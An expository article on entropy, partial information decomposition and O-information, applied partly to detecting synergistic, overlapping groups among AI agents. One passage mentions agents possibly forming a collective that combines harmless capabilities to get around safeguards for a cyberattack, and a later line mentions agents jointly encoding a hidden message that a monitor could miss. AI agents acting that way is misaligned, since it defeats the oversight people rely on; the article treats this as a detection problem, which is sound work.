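# Higher-Order Information Measures and the Detection of Overlapping Synergistic Groups

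## Information found in a group but not in its pairs

Higher-order information measures describe how three or more variables depend on one another. They belong to information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. The theory's basic tool, mutual information, compares two things at a time, so it can miss some dependence. For example, any two of three variables can together determine the third, even though every pair is independent. Information that several variables carry jointly but no smaller subset of them carries is called synergistic information, or synergy.

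Researchers have looked for synergy in neurons and genes, and *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2019) looks for it in Baroque music scores. More recently, researchers have applied the same measures to groups of AI agents, which are programs that run on a language model and make their own choices while pursuing a task. They hope to distinguish agents that work as a team from agents that are only a collection of individuals. Synergistic groups can share members, which makes them harder to find and the results harder to interpret.

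### Entropy, mutual information and conditional mutual information

Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks at it. In bits, it equals

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Varley (2023), in *Information Theory for Complex Systems Scientists*, compares two dice. The fair one has an entropy of $\log_2 6$, about 2.585 bits. The loaded one shows a 2 two-thirds of the time and each other face with probability 1/15, which brings the entropy down to about 1.69 bits: a gambler who knows about the loading has less left to find out. The figures also count questions. Entropy is the average number of yes/no questions per roll that a clever questioner needs, as long as the questions may cover many rolls at once. (For one roll of the fair die on its own, the best strategy averages 2⅔ questions.)

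The same formula gives the joint entropy of several variables, such as $H(X,Y)$, when their combined state is treated as a single variable. The conditional entropy $H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) - H(Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known.

Mutual information is the difference that knowing $Y$ makes:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y).$$

Suppose $X$ is a roll of the fair die and $Y$ records only whether the roll was odd or even. Learning $Y$ leaves three equally likely faces, or $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits of uncertainty. So $Y$ provides 2.585 − 1.585 = 1 bit of information about $X$. Mutual information is the same in both directions, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

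Conditional mutual information is what $Y$ adds about $X$ for someone who already knows a further variable $Z$:

$$I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) - H(X|Y,Z).$$

If a controller broadcasts a random bit $Z$ to two agents, and each repeats it with an independent 10% chance of error, their outputs agree 82% of the time and share about 0.32 bits of mutual information. For an observer who knows $Z$, the mutual information is zero, because the only uncertainty left in each output is its independent error. Varley calls this a common driver effect. A network map based only on pairwise mutual information would link the two agents even though neither influences the other.

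Conditioning can also increase mutual information. According to *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008), redundancy between $Y$ and $Z$ lowers the conditional value and synergy between them raises it. For single bits, a very simple set-up produces the largest possible increase, from 0 to 1 bit.

### Three agents and a parity bit

Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 by independently tossing a fair coin. Agent C sees both choices and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. This rule, called exclusive-or (XOR), gives the parity of the two choices, meaning whether the number of ones is odd or even. The four possible joint outcomes each have probability 1/4.

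| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the columns for A and C, the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 each appear once, as they would for two fair coins. Knowing that A is 1 still leaves even odds on C, because C also depends on B. Here $H(A) = H(C) = 1$ and $H(A,C) = 2$, so $I(A;C) = 1 + 1 - 2 = 0$. The same calculation gives zero for the other two pairs.

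Once the observer learns what B chose, C matches A if B chose 0 and is the opposite of A if B chose 1. A then determines C, so $I(A;C|B) = H(C|B) - H(C|A,B) = 1 - 0 = 1$ bit. A and B together give all of C's single bit, although neither gives any of it alone.

The table does not show that C is the agent computing the parity. Any two columns determine the third by the same rule, so the records would be identical if B computed the parity of A and C instead.

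If C ignored the others and tossed its own coin, there would be eight equally likely outcomes instead of four, but every two-column table would stay the same. *Hyperharmonic analysis for the study of high-order information-theoretic signals* (2020) makes this point with the matrix of pairwise mutual informations. Its off-diagonal entries are all zero in both cases, so any network drawn from it would be the same. Checking slightly larger sets helps only in some cases. For example, suppose ten agents have bits that are random except that they always contain an even number of ones. Any nine of them behave like nine independent coins, so checking every set of up to nine agents would reveal no dependence.

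This is an extreme case, and errors in C affect it differently from bias in B. If C makes a mistake one time in ten, the pairs stay exactly independent and the information that A and B jointly carry about C shrinks from 1 bit to about 0.53. If C is accurate but B's coin lands on 0 nine times in ten, C mostly repeats A, and A alone carries about 0.53 bits about C. Real agents seldom behave like fair coins, so some of the dependence should usually be visible in pairs and the rest only in the group.

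### Three agents with the same bit

For contrast, let A be a coin toss and let B and C be copies of it, so only 000 and 111 can occur. The values below compare the copies with the parity trio and with three independent coins. All entropies and informations are in bits.

| | Parity | Copies | Independent coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible joint outcomes | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Entropy of each agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
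| Joint entropy of all three | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Mutual information in each pair | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, given the remaining agent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Information that two agents jointly carry about the remaining one | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows that two agents jointly carry 1 bit about the third in both the parity trio and the copying trio, so this total cannot distinguish the two cases. An observer can get that bit from either agent alone in the copying trio but needs both agents in the parity trio.

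If the record of one copying agent is lost, the other two still contain all the information, but if the record of one parity agent is lost, the remaining two are columns of noise, and no analysis of them will recover the link. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe this as a general trade-off in which redundancy makes a system robust and synergy makes it efficient but fragile.

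*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced the standard vocabulary for these cases. It treats one variable as the target and the others as sources of information about it.

- **Redundant information** is information about the target that an observer can read from any one of several sources. In the copying trio, A and B are redundant sources about C.
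- **Unique information** is information about the target that only one source provides. Williams and Beer's example has one source that copies the target and another that never varies.
- **Synergistic information** is information that the sources carry jointly and no smaller subset of them carries. In the parity trio, all the information that A and B carry about C is of this kind.

Two sources can provide the same amount of information about a target without providing the same information. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) gives an example in which the target consists of two independent bits and each source reveals a different one. Each source provides exactly 1 bit, but none of that information is redundant.

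Most real cases mix the three kinds of information, as eyesight does. Both eyes see the middle of a scene, so that information is redundant. Only the left eye sees the far left, so that information is unique to it. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) gives stereoscopic depth as an example of synergy. A person with one eye shut can still judge distance from shading and relative size, so strictly only the depth information that comes from comparing the two eyes' images is synergistic.

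In *Multivariate information measures*, Timme, Alford and colleagues (2012) point out that researchers who started from similar loose definitions of these terms developed measures that give different results. Williams and Beer's method for quantifying them, partial information decomposition, requires choosing how to measure redundancy. O-information, a single score for any group, avoids that choice but gives only the balance between redundancy and synergy, which is −1 bit for the parity trio and +1 bit for the copies.

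### Groups that share members

If every employee of a firm belongs to exactly one department, the departments form a partition of the employees. The firm's committees do not form a partition if one employee, Maria, sits on both the hiring committee and the budget committee. To force them into one, we would have to remove Maria from one of the committees or merge the two into a larger committee that doesn't exist. *Community detection in networks* (2016) calls a division that allows shared members a cover.

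Synergistic groups, meaning sets of three or more variables whose dependence is mostly synergy, can overlap in the same way. Let A, B and D be independent fair coin flips, let C be the parity of A and B, and let E be the parity of A and D. Then {A, B, C} and {A, D, E} are both parity groups, and both contain A. A partition that keeps A with B and C separates it from D and E. Those two have zero mutual information as a pair, so the second group can't be detected from them alone.

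By the definition above, {B, C, D, E} is also a synergistic group, although nobody designed it as one. The parity of B and C always equals A's bit, and so does the parity of D and E. The four bits therefore always include an even number of ones, while any three of them are independent. No agent computes anything from these four bits, and A, whose bit links the two pairs, is not in the group.

Copying can also increase the number of groups. Griffith and Koch add a copy of one input to the parity case. For the agents above, a copy of A together with B determines C just as well as A and B do, so there are two overlapping groups instead of one, but the synergistic information is still 1 bit. A long list of overlapping groups may therefore reflect a few copied outputs rather than additional cooperation.

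### From a pattern to a unit

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asks when a system of several language models is "merely a collection of individual agents" and when it is an integrated collective. The distinction matters for safety. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, worry that simple AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent with capabilities and goals that differ from those of any member. They mention that agents could combine individually harmless capabilities to get around safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. If such a collective showed up as synergy, an inspector who examined the agents one or two at a time could miss it, and a measure of synergy would be a natural way to detect it.

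Riedl and Rosas partly share this view. They hold that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. This makes synergy necessary for emergence but leaves open whether it is sufficient, let alone sufficient for agency. One difficult case is the one-time pad, a cipher in which each bit of the coded text is the parity of a message bit and a random key bit. If the message bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the three bits form exactly the parity trio described above. They have as much synergy as three bits can have, yet nobody would say that the message, the key and the coded text act together as a unit.

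The opposite mismatch also seems possible. A squad of agents that carries out one order in lockstep resembles the copying trio and would score as redundant, although it may well act as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues include a "synchronized team" among the intuitive examples of collective agency. Part of the difficulty is that the measures depend only on the joint distribution of the variables, and different mechanisms can produce the same distribution, as *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) explains.

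If a measure marks some AI agents as a synergistic group, does the group act as a unit, with goals that help predict what its members do together, or is there only a pattern in their outputs?

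## Splitting information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts

Testing whether a synergistic group acts as a unit first requires measuring its synergy, which mutual information alone does not do, as the copying and parity trios showed. Williams and Beer's partial information decomposition (PID) splits the total mutual information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. It works for any number of sources, and with three or more, some parts correspond to groups that share members. However, Shannon's theory does not determine how to measure redundancy. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on the best one.

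### Two sources and a missing equation

Call the sources A and B and the target Y. Write R for the redundant information, U with a subscript for each source's unique information, and S for the synergy. Then

$$I(A,B;Y) = R + U_A + U_B + S$$

$$I(A;Y) = R + U_A$$

$$I(B;Y) = R + U_B.$$

Researchers can estimate the three mutual informations on the left from data. Jansma, Mediano and Rosas (2024) point out in *The Fast Möbius Transform* that this gives three equations with four unknowns. One of the parts, usually R, must therefore be defined separately, and the other three follow from it.

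The equations do settle one thing. Subtracting the two lower ones from the top one gives

$$S - R = I(A,B;Y) - I(A;Y) - I(B;Y),$$

so every version of PID for two sources agrees on the difference between synergy and redundancy. Before 2010 many researchers used this difference, called interaction information, as a measure of synergy in its own right and were puzzled when it came out negative. Williams and Beer's explanation is that it mixes two quantities. A value of zero can mean that there is no synergy, or half a bit of synergy alongside half a bit of redundancy.

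If none of the parts may be negative, S must also lie between two limits:

$$\max\{0,\; I(A,B;Y) - I(A;Y) - I(B;Y)\} \;\le\; S \;\le\; I(A,B;Y) - \max\{I(A;Y),\, I(B;Y)\}.$$

The lower and upper limits on synergy are both 1 bit for the parity trio and both 0 for the copies, so they fix its value in each case. The limits usually differ, and *On extractable shared information* (2017) describes the bounds that follow from Williams and Beer's conditions as crude. Suppose software is released only if agents A and B both approve it, and each decides by a fair coin toss. Each vote alone carries 0.31 bits about the outcome and the two together carry 0.81, so the synergy could be anything from 0.19 to 0.50 bits.

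Griffith and Koch (2012) chose the lower figure, reasoning that the two votes are independent, so they have nothing in common and cannot be redundant about anything. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues argue the opposite in *Reconsidering unique information* (2014). When both agents refuse, an observer can conclude from either refusal alone that the software will not go live. The votes therefore share information about the outcome, even though neither gives any information about the other. This redundancy comes from the rule that produces the target and is called mechanistic redundancy.

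### Four ways to fill the gap

Williams and Beer's own redundancy function, I_min, works through the target's outcomes one at a time. For each outcome $y$ it takes the information that a source provides about that outcome,

$$I(Y{=}y;A) = \sum_a p(a|y)\log_2\frac{p(y|a)}{p(y)},$$

keeps the smaller of the two sources' values, and averages:

$$I_{\min} = \sum_y p(y)\,\min\{I(Y{=}y;A),\; I(Y{=}y;B)\}.$$

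The idea is that whatever the less informative source provides about an outcome, the other one provides too.

Minimum mutual information (MMI) averages first and takes the minimum afterwards:

$$R_{\text{MMI}} = \min\{I(A;Y),\, I(B;Y)\}.$$

Minimum mutual information (MMI) is popular because it is easy to compute. It assigns the largest redundancy that keeps every part non-negative, which also maximizes synergy, and it never gives the less informative source any unique information. Liardi and colleagues note that MMI gives the same answer as I_min and several other functions when two sources and a single target variable follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Riedl and Rosas caution that it may be inappropriate in other cases, though it still gives an upper bound on redundancy.

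BROJA takes its name from the initials of its five authors. In Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, the starting point is an operational idea of unique information, which amounts to a contest between two gamblers. One sees A, the other sees B, and both bet on Y. A has unique information only if there is some bet in which the gambler who sees A does better. The gamblers' winnings depend on how A relates to Y and how B relates to Y, and the relation between A and B makes no difference. So BROJA considers every joint distribution $Q$ that leaves those two relations as they are, and finds the one in which the sources jointly carry the least information:

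$$S_{\text{BROJA}} = I(A,B;Y) - \min_Q I_Q(A,B;Y).$$

In the parity trio, each agent and the target are distributed like two independent coin tosses. Three independent coins therefore qualify as a $Q$ with zero joint information, so the synergy is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. In the approval example, the two votes relate to the outcome in the same way, so a permitted $Q$ can make them copies of each other. The joint information then drops from 0.81 to 0.31 bits, and the synergy is 0.50 bits. Liardi and colleagues record a common complaint that the method compares the real system with an imaginary one whose sources can be far more correlated. The approval example illustrates this, because the real votes were independent coin tosses.

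Synergistic disclosure defines synergy directly, using an idea that Liardi and colleagues trace to research on data privacy. Imagine a clerk who sees both A and B and may publish one statement V about them, on condition that V reveals nothing about A by itself and nothing about B by itself. The synergy is the most that such a statement can reveal about Y:

$$S_{\text{disc}} = \max_V I(V;Y), \quad V \text{ independent of } A \text{ and of } B.$$

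For two approval votes, the best permitted statement is whether the votes differ. It carries 0.31 bits of information about the outcome, which is between Griffith and Koch's value and BROJA's.

### The two-bit copy

The definitions differ most on an example from Griffith and Koch. The sources A and B are independent coin tosses and the target is the pair of results, so each source reveals a different bit.

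Each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4, and knowing either coin raises the probability of the true outcome to 1/2. Each source therefore provides 1 bit about every outcome. The minimum over the sources is 1 bit, so I_min gives a redundancy of 1 bit, which leaves no unique information. The total is 2 bits, so the remaining bit is synergy. MMI gives the same result.

BROJA gives no redundancy, no synergy, and 1 bit of unique information for each source. The target records both coins, so fixing its joint distribution with each coin fixes the whole distribution. The original distribution is therefore the only possible $Q$, and the subtraction that defines synergy gives zero.

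| Target | Possible synergy | I_min | MMI | BROJA | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One bit that A and B both copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether A and B both approve | 0.19 to 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| The pair (A, B), independent coins | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The pair (A, B), never both 1 | 0 to 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

Most people's intuition agrees with BROJA here. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) criticised I_min soon after I_min was published, and this example became the standard objection. In *A Measure of Synergy Based on Union Information*, Gomes and Figueiredo (2024) put I_min and MMI in a class of measures that depend on the amount of information rather than its content. The example can also be read as two unrelated systems, with A determining the first half of the target and B the second.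 Neither system has any synergy, yet analysing them together with I_min or MMI gives a full bit of synergy.

The other answer has some merit, though. The parity of the two coins is a property of the pair that neither coin reveals alone, which is why disclosure also gives 1 bit. For redundancy, suppose we rename the four outcomes red (00), green (01), blue (10) and yellow (11). If the true outcome is red, A's coin rules out blue and yellow, and B's rules out green and yellow, so both rule out yellow. Someone who sees only the colours has no reason to think the target consists of two separate bits, and can fairly describe the exclusion of yellow as shared.

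The dispute matters in practice because tests for emergence use targets such as the joint next move of two agents. If the agents never interact and each repeats its own last move, this target is a two-bit copy, and a researcher who applies MMI will find one bit of synergy between them.

The last row of the table removes one outcome, so that A and B are never both 1 and the other three combinations are equally likely. Williams and Beer used this system to illustrate I_min. Gomes and Figueiredo use it to criticize a measure by Artemy Kolchinsky. That measure agrees with BROJA on the standard test, the two-bit copy, but here it gives a synergy of −0.25 bits, which is not a sensible value.

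### Three or more sources

With three agents numbered 1, 2 and 3, an observer might learn something about the target from agent 1 alone, from agents 1 and 2 together, or from either of two different pairs. Williams and Beer give each such possibility its own part, or atom, and label it with the groups that provide the information. The atom "{1,2} or {2,3}" is the information that an observer can get from agents 1 and 2 together or from agents 2 and 3 together, but not from any single agent or from agents 1 and 3 together. The two groups overlap in agent 2.

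A label never lists a group together with a larger group that contains it, because anyone who has agents 1 and 2 already has agent 1. Mathematicians call a collection with this property an antichain. Three sources have 18 of them, which Griffith and Koch sort as follows:

- **Unique:** three atoms, one for each agent.
- **Redundant:** seven atoms that a single agent provides and so does somebody else, such as "1 or 2" and "1 or {2,3}".
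- **Synergistic:** eight atoms that no single agent provides. Four name one group each: the three pairs and the full trio. The other four name two or three overlapping pairs.

To find the size of each atom, Williams and Beer arrange the antichains in a lattice, an ordering in which one antichain lies below another if every group in the upper one contains some group from the lower one. So "1 or 2" lies below "1", which lies below "{1,2}". A redundancy function gives each position the total information that all of its groups have in common, and that total includes everything further down. The atom is whatever is new at that position:

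$$\text{atom}(\alpha) = R(\alpha) - \sum_{\beta \text{ below } \alpha} \text{atom}(\beta).$$

This step-by-step subtraction is a case of Möbius inversion, which recovers individual values from running totals.

Griffith and Koch's example of a copied input illustrates the subtraction. Let Y be the parity of agents 1 and 2, and let agent 3 copy agent 1. The pairs {1,2} and {2,3} both determine Y, so the redundancy at "{1,2} or {2,3}" is 1 bit. Every position below it includes a single agent or the pair {1,3}, none of which carries any information about Y, so those atoms are all zero and this one is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. At "{1,2}", which is higher up, the redundancy is again 1 bit, but the atom at "{1,2} or {2,3}" already accounts for it, so the atom at "{1,2}" is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

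Griffith and Koch also give a case with three overlapping groups. Three agents each see a different pair of three random bits, and the target is the parity of all three bits. No agent alone has any information about the target, but any two agents together see all three bits. The one bit of information about the target therefore belongs to the atom "{1,2} or {1,3} or {2,3}".

In the earlier five-agent example, C is the parity of A and B, and E is the parity of A and D. The method's answer depends on which agent is the target. If C is the target, the method assigns the bit to "{A,B} or {B,D,E}", two groups that share B. If A is the target, it assigns the bit to "{B,C} or {D,E}", which have no agent in common. These labels list only the sources, so each group matches a synergistic group in the sense used so far only after the target is added.

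The price of this detail is the number of atoms.

| Sources | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms | 4 | 18 | 166 | 7,579 | 7,828,352 |

For eight sources, by Williams and Beer's figure, there are more than $5 \times 10^{22}$.

### Properties that cannot all hold

BROJA gives the intuitive answer for the two-bit copy, but it works only for two sources. Rauh and colleagues showed that it cannot, in general, be extended to a nonnegative decomposition on Williams and Beer's lattice for three or more sources.

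The proof by Rauh and colleagues starts from Williams and Beer's three conditions for a redundancy function. The order of the sources must not matter. The redundancy of a single source must equal its mutual information with the target. Adding a source must never increase redundancy, and must leave it unchanged if the new source contains an existing one. Rauh and colleagues add two attractive requirements. No atom may be negative, and when the target is the pair of sources, redundancy must equal the mutual information between the two sources. This last requirement, the identity axiom, gives independent coins zero redundancy in the two-bit copy.

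Now let the sources be the parity trio A, B and C, and let the target be all three bits together. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the target contains 2 bits of information.

1. The target is equivalent to the pair (A, B), with the outcomes renamed. A and B are independent, so by the identity axiom their redundancy is zero. The same holds for the other pairs, and hence for all three agents.
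2. The target is also equivalent to the pair made up of A and the combination (B, C). Those two share 1 bit, because B and C determine A. So the atom "A or {B,C}" contains 1 bit.
3. By the same argument "B or {A,C}" and "C or {A,B}" contain 1 bit each, which makes 3 bits.
4. All three atoms lie below "{A,B} or {A,C} or {B,C}", whose redundancy can't exceed the 2 bits in the target. That atom must therefore be −1 bit or lower.

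So no redundancy function can meet all the requirements at once. According to Liardi and colleagues, *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) strengthened the theorem by showing that the condition on adding sources is unnecessary. They also state that a weaker form of the identity axiom, covering only independent sources, is enough to cause the conflict.

No measure can keep every desired property, and the existing measures differ in which they give up. I_min and MMI give up the identity axiom, and so do not give the intuitive answer for the two-bit copy. Several measures allow negative atoms, which their supporters interpret as misinformation, meaning that seeing the source makes an observer less accurate. Daniel Chicharro has proposed giving up the assumption that renaming outcomes changes nothing. A target made of two bits would then be treated differently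 from a target with four colours, even if the probabilities were identical. Kolchinsky would drop the equations that tie synergy to redundancy, but the parts would then no longer add up to the total.

Liardi and colleagues tested each of the 19 measures for about twenty properties. BROJA satisfies the most, 16, but no measure satisfies as many as the known theorems permit. They see this gap as a sign that the properties have further incompatibilities nobody has found yet.

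Because the requirements conflict, Riedl and Rosas conclude that no version is universally preferable and that researchers should choose according to the question, the data and their knowledge of the domain. Liardi and colleagues offer some guidance for this choice. The parts need to be non-negative if a researcher treats them as quantities of information that a person could transmit or exploit, but they can be negative in a study of how evidence shifts beliefs. For small, noisy data sets, researchers need a function that changes smoothly with the estimated probabilities.

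This seems right, but it relies heavily on researchers' honesty. The two-bit copy has either 1 bit of synergy or none, depending on the function, so a team that picks its function after seeing the scores can choose the result it prefers. Researchers who claim synergy should at least choose the function in advance and name it, and ideally also report the result under a second one. For two sources, the limits given earlier offer an easier check. If the lower limit is above zero, every non-negative decomposition includes some synergy, and only the amount is in dispute.

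### What the choice of target commits one to

PID requires a target, which the researcher has to choose when studying a group of agents. The target might be the group's success at its task, the output of one member, or the joint state of all members. Each choice limits what the analysis can find. For example, agents that jointly encode a hidden message could carry one bit of synergistic information about the message and none about task success, so an analysis of task success would miss it.

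Synergy is also asymmetric, in that it depends on which variable is the target. In the system where A and B are never both 1, I_min assigns A and B a third of a bit of synergy about the pair (A, B). If the pair and B are the sources and A is the target, the synergy is zero because the pair alone determines A, even though the variables and their probabilities are the same.

Enlarging the target can reduce synergy. Under BROJA, A and B have 1 bit of synergy about their parity C. Rauh and colleagues show that if the target also includes A's and B's own bits, the synergy falls to zero and the information becomes unique. A researcher who records a team's complete state as the target, instead of its result, can therefore miss the synergy. Adding a source can also remove synergy. In one of Griffith and Koch's examples, a third source already contains the parity, so the information that the first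 two provide only together becomes redundant with it. In a team of agents, adding a supervisor that repeats the final answer would have this effect.

A researcher also cannot generally decompose the information about a compound target piece by piece. Ordinary mutual information allows this because the information about two things is the information about the first plus the information about the second once the first is known. Suppose A and B are independent coin flips, and the target consists of A's bit and the parity of both.

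- **Parity first:** Neither source alone carries any information about the parity. Once the parity is known, each coin determines the other, so both sources provide A's bit. The redundancy comes to 1 bit.
- **A's bit first:** B provides nothing about it. Once A's bit is known, only B provides any information about the parity. The redundancy comes to 0.

Liardi and colleagues proved that no redundancy function that meets Williams and Beer's three conditions can avoid this conflict, even for two sources, and *Novel Inconsistency Results* proved the same independently. In a study of several features of a team's behaviour, the order of the steps would affect the result. O-information avoids this choice by scoring all the variables together, with no target.

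### Making the computation feasible

Even once the target and redundancy function are chosen, the subtraction over the lattice becomes slow as sources are added. Standard software had to construct every antichain, order them, and solve for the atoms one by one. Jansma and colleagues report that this worked in practice for up to three sources.

The fast Möbius transform avoids working out the ordering. Each atom is a sum of redundancies with coefficients of 1, −1 or 0, and a formula gives any coefficient directly by comparing two antichains. For each antichain, it lists every subset of the groups' complements, where a group's complement is the set of sources it leaves out. The coefficient depends on the subsets that appear on the lower antichain's list but not on the upper one's. If none of these contains another, the coefficient is 1 when their number is even and −1 when it is odd. Otherwise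 it is 0. About 99.5% of the coefficients for five sources are zero, so the whole table fits in less than 400 kilobytes. A laptop can produce it in under an hour, and it only needs to be computed once. For six sources, the table would probably take more than 400 gigabytes. The single atom that requires all the sources together can be computed without building the lattice, using a related formula whose number of terms doubles with each added source and reaches about a thousand for ten sources.

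As a demonstration, Jansma and colleagues decomposed the information that five frequency bands of the brain's electrical activity carry about its functional organisation. Computing all 7,579 atoms took less than a minute. Without correcting for multiple comparisons, they found 27 atoms that stood out from a null model, 26 of which involved at least one group of two or more bands. The list is short partly because they used MMI as the redundancy function, which depends only on how much information each group carries. With five sources, MMI can give non-zero values to at most 31 atoms, one for each possible group. An analyst who used MMI to look for overlapping groups of agents would face the same restriction.

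Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, take a different route and give up on individual atoms. They look for averages over all the atoms that come out the same whichever redundancy function one prefers, which they originally called Shannon invariants. The average degree of redundancy is the number of single sources that can provide a typical piece of information about the target:

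$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)}.$$

The formula works because adding up the single sources' informations counts each atom once for every individual source in its label. The average degree of vulnerability is the number of sources whose loss would make a typical piece of information inaccessible:

$$\bar v = \frac{\sum_j I(X_j;Y\,|\,\text{all other sources})}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)}.$$

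Three sources that are each a copy of the target have $\bar r = 3$ and $\bar v = 0$, while three sources whose parity is the target have $\bar r = 0$ and $\bar v = 3$. Computing both averages for ten sources takes only 21 mutual informations, but most of those involve nine or ten sources at once and are hard to estimate from short records.

Vulnerability is directly related to overlap because it counts the members that belong to every group in an atom's label. In the five-agent example with C as the target, the groups {A,B} and {B,D,E} share B, so $\bar v = 1$. With A as the target, the groups {B,C} and {D,E} have no common member, so $\bar v = 0$ and losing any one agent still leaves an intact pair. Both cases have $\bar r = 0$ because no single agent is informative.

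Gutknecht and colleagues tested whether vulnerability predicts real damage. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and then disabled neurons one at a time. Disabling neurons that contributed more to $\bar v$ tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Training with dropout, which disables a random neuron at each step, cut a layer's vulnerability by roughly a factor of 100 and left accuracy almost unchanged. They also computed the averages for a network layer with 2,048 sources, far too many for any full decomposition.

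However, redundancy and synergy can cancel out in these averages. Suppose the target has two bits. The first is the parity of agents 1 and 2, and agents 3 and 4 each hold a copy of the second. Then $\bar r$ and $\bar v$ are both 1, as if a single agent held all the information. Computing them separately for each pair reveals the parity pair, because $\bar r$ and $\bar v$ are 0 and 2 for agents 1 and 2, but 2 and 0 for agents 3 and 4. But the analyst has to know which pairs to try, and trying every possible group would require the computation that the averages were meant to avoid.

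## O-information, a single score for any group

O-information scores a whole group for its balance of redundancy and synergy. Researchers calculate it from entropies alone, without choosing a target or a redundancy function. It equals total correlation (TC), which Watanabe introduced in 1960, minus dual total correlation (DTC), which Han introduced in the 1970s. Both measure how strongly a group's members depend on one another.

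### Total correlation and dual total correlation

Suppose an observer wants to record what $n$ agents did in as few bits as possible. Describing each agent separately takes the sum of their entropies. Describing them together takes only the joint entropy, which is smaller if the agents depend on one another. TC is the saving:

$$\text{TC} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(X_i) - H(X_1,\dots,X_n).$$

DTC starts from the joint entropy and removes each agent's private part, meaning the uncertainty about that agent that remains for someone who has seen all the others. Writing $X_{-i}$ for everyone except agent $i$,

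$$\text{DTC} = H(X_1,\dots,X_n) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(X_i|X_{-i}).$$

The remainder is uncertainty that at least two agents share. Both measures are zero exactly when all the agents are independent. They both equal the mutual information for two agents, but can differ for three or more.

In both the copying and parity trios, the separate entropies add up to 3 bits. The joint entropy is 1 bit for copying and 2 bits for parity, so TC is 2 bits for copying and 1 bit for parity. Any two agents determine the third in both trios, so no agent has private information and DTC equals the joint entropy, 1 bit for copying and 2 bits for parity.

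Rosas and colleagues interpret TC as the strength of the constraints on the group and DTC as the amount of randomness its members share. The copying trio has two constraints (B equals A, and C equals A) and one shared random bit. The parity trio has one constraint (the number of ones is even) and two shared random bits. O-information, written Ω, is the difference:

$$\Omega = \text{TC} - \text{DTC}.$$

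It is +1 bit for the copies and −1 bit for the parity trio. A positive score means that redundancy outweighs synergy, and a negative score means the reverse. The sum of the two measures is called S-information, and it also equals the sum of each agent's mutual information with the rest of the group:

$$\text{TC} + \text{DTC} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_i;X_{-i}).$$

S-information is 3 bits for both trios, so the variables in each are equally strongly dependent, and only the kind of dependence differs. Ryan James and colleagues studied both quantities in 2011, calling the sum "very mutual information" and the difference "enigmatic information". Rosas and colleagues gave them their present names in 2019. The O stands for organisational structure.

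### The entropy formula and larger parity groups

An agent's private part is the joint entropy of the whole group minus the entropy of the group without that agent. Substituting this into DTC gives the formula that most software uses:

$$\Omega = (n-2)\,H(X_1,\dots,X_n) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[H(X_i) - H(X_{-i})\right].$$

The first term is the entropy of the whole group, multiplied by $n-2$. For each agent, the sum adds that agent's entropy and subtracts the joint entropy of the others. For the parity trio, this gives 1 × 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1.

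The formula needs only $2n+1$ entropies, or 21 for ten agents, so it remains usable in groups far too large for a full partial information decomposition. But about half of those 21 entropies involve nine or ten agents at once, and estimating them from a short record introduces bias.

Now let the parity rule (an even number of ones) cover $n$ agents. Any $n-1$ of them behave like independent coins and determine the last one, so the whole group and every group with one agent missing have an entropy of $n-1$ bits, and each agent has an entropy of 1 bit:

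$$\Omega = (n-2)(n-1) + n\,[1-(n-1)] = 2-n.$$

So parity groups of three, five and ten agents score −1, −3 and −8. TC stays at 1 bit because there is only one constraint, while DTC grows to $n-1$. For $n$ copies of one coin, TC is $n-1$ and DTC is 1, so the score is $n-2$. Rosas and colleagues proved that these are the lowest and highest possible scores for agents with one bit each, and that only parity groups and copies reach them. Interaction information, the difference that earlier researchers used for two sources and a target, is less helpful in larger groups because for parity it alternates between −1 and +1 as the group grows.

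A group's score can fall as the number of agents that an observer has to see together grows, even if the agents carry no more synergistic information about any one member. In the ten-agent parity group, nine agents jointly carry 1 bit about the tenth, just as two carry 1 bit about the third in the trio.

### What adds up and what cancels

Every agent enters the formula in the same way, so the score doesn't depend on which agent is the target. For three agents, it equals redundancy minus synergy for any choice of target, and every redundancy function gives the same difference.

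The score of any pair is zero, however strongly the two agents depend on each other. With $n=2$ the first term vanishes, and "everyone except agent 1" is agent 2, so the remaining terms cancel. Scores add up over independent subsystems, so ten agents that form five independent pairs also score zero.

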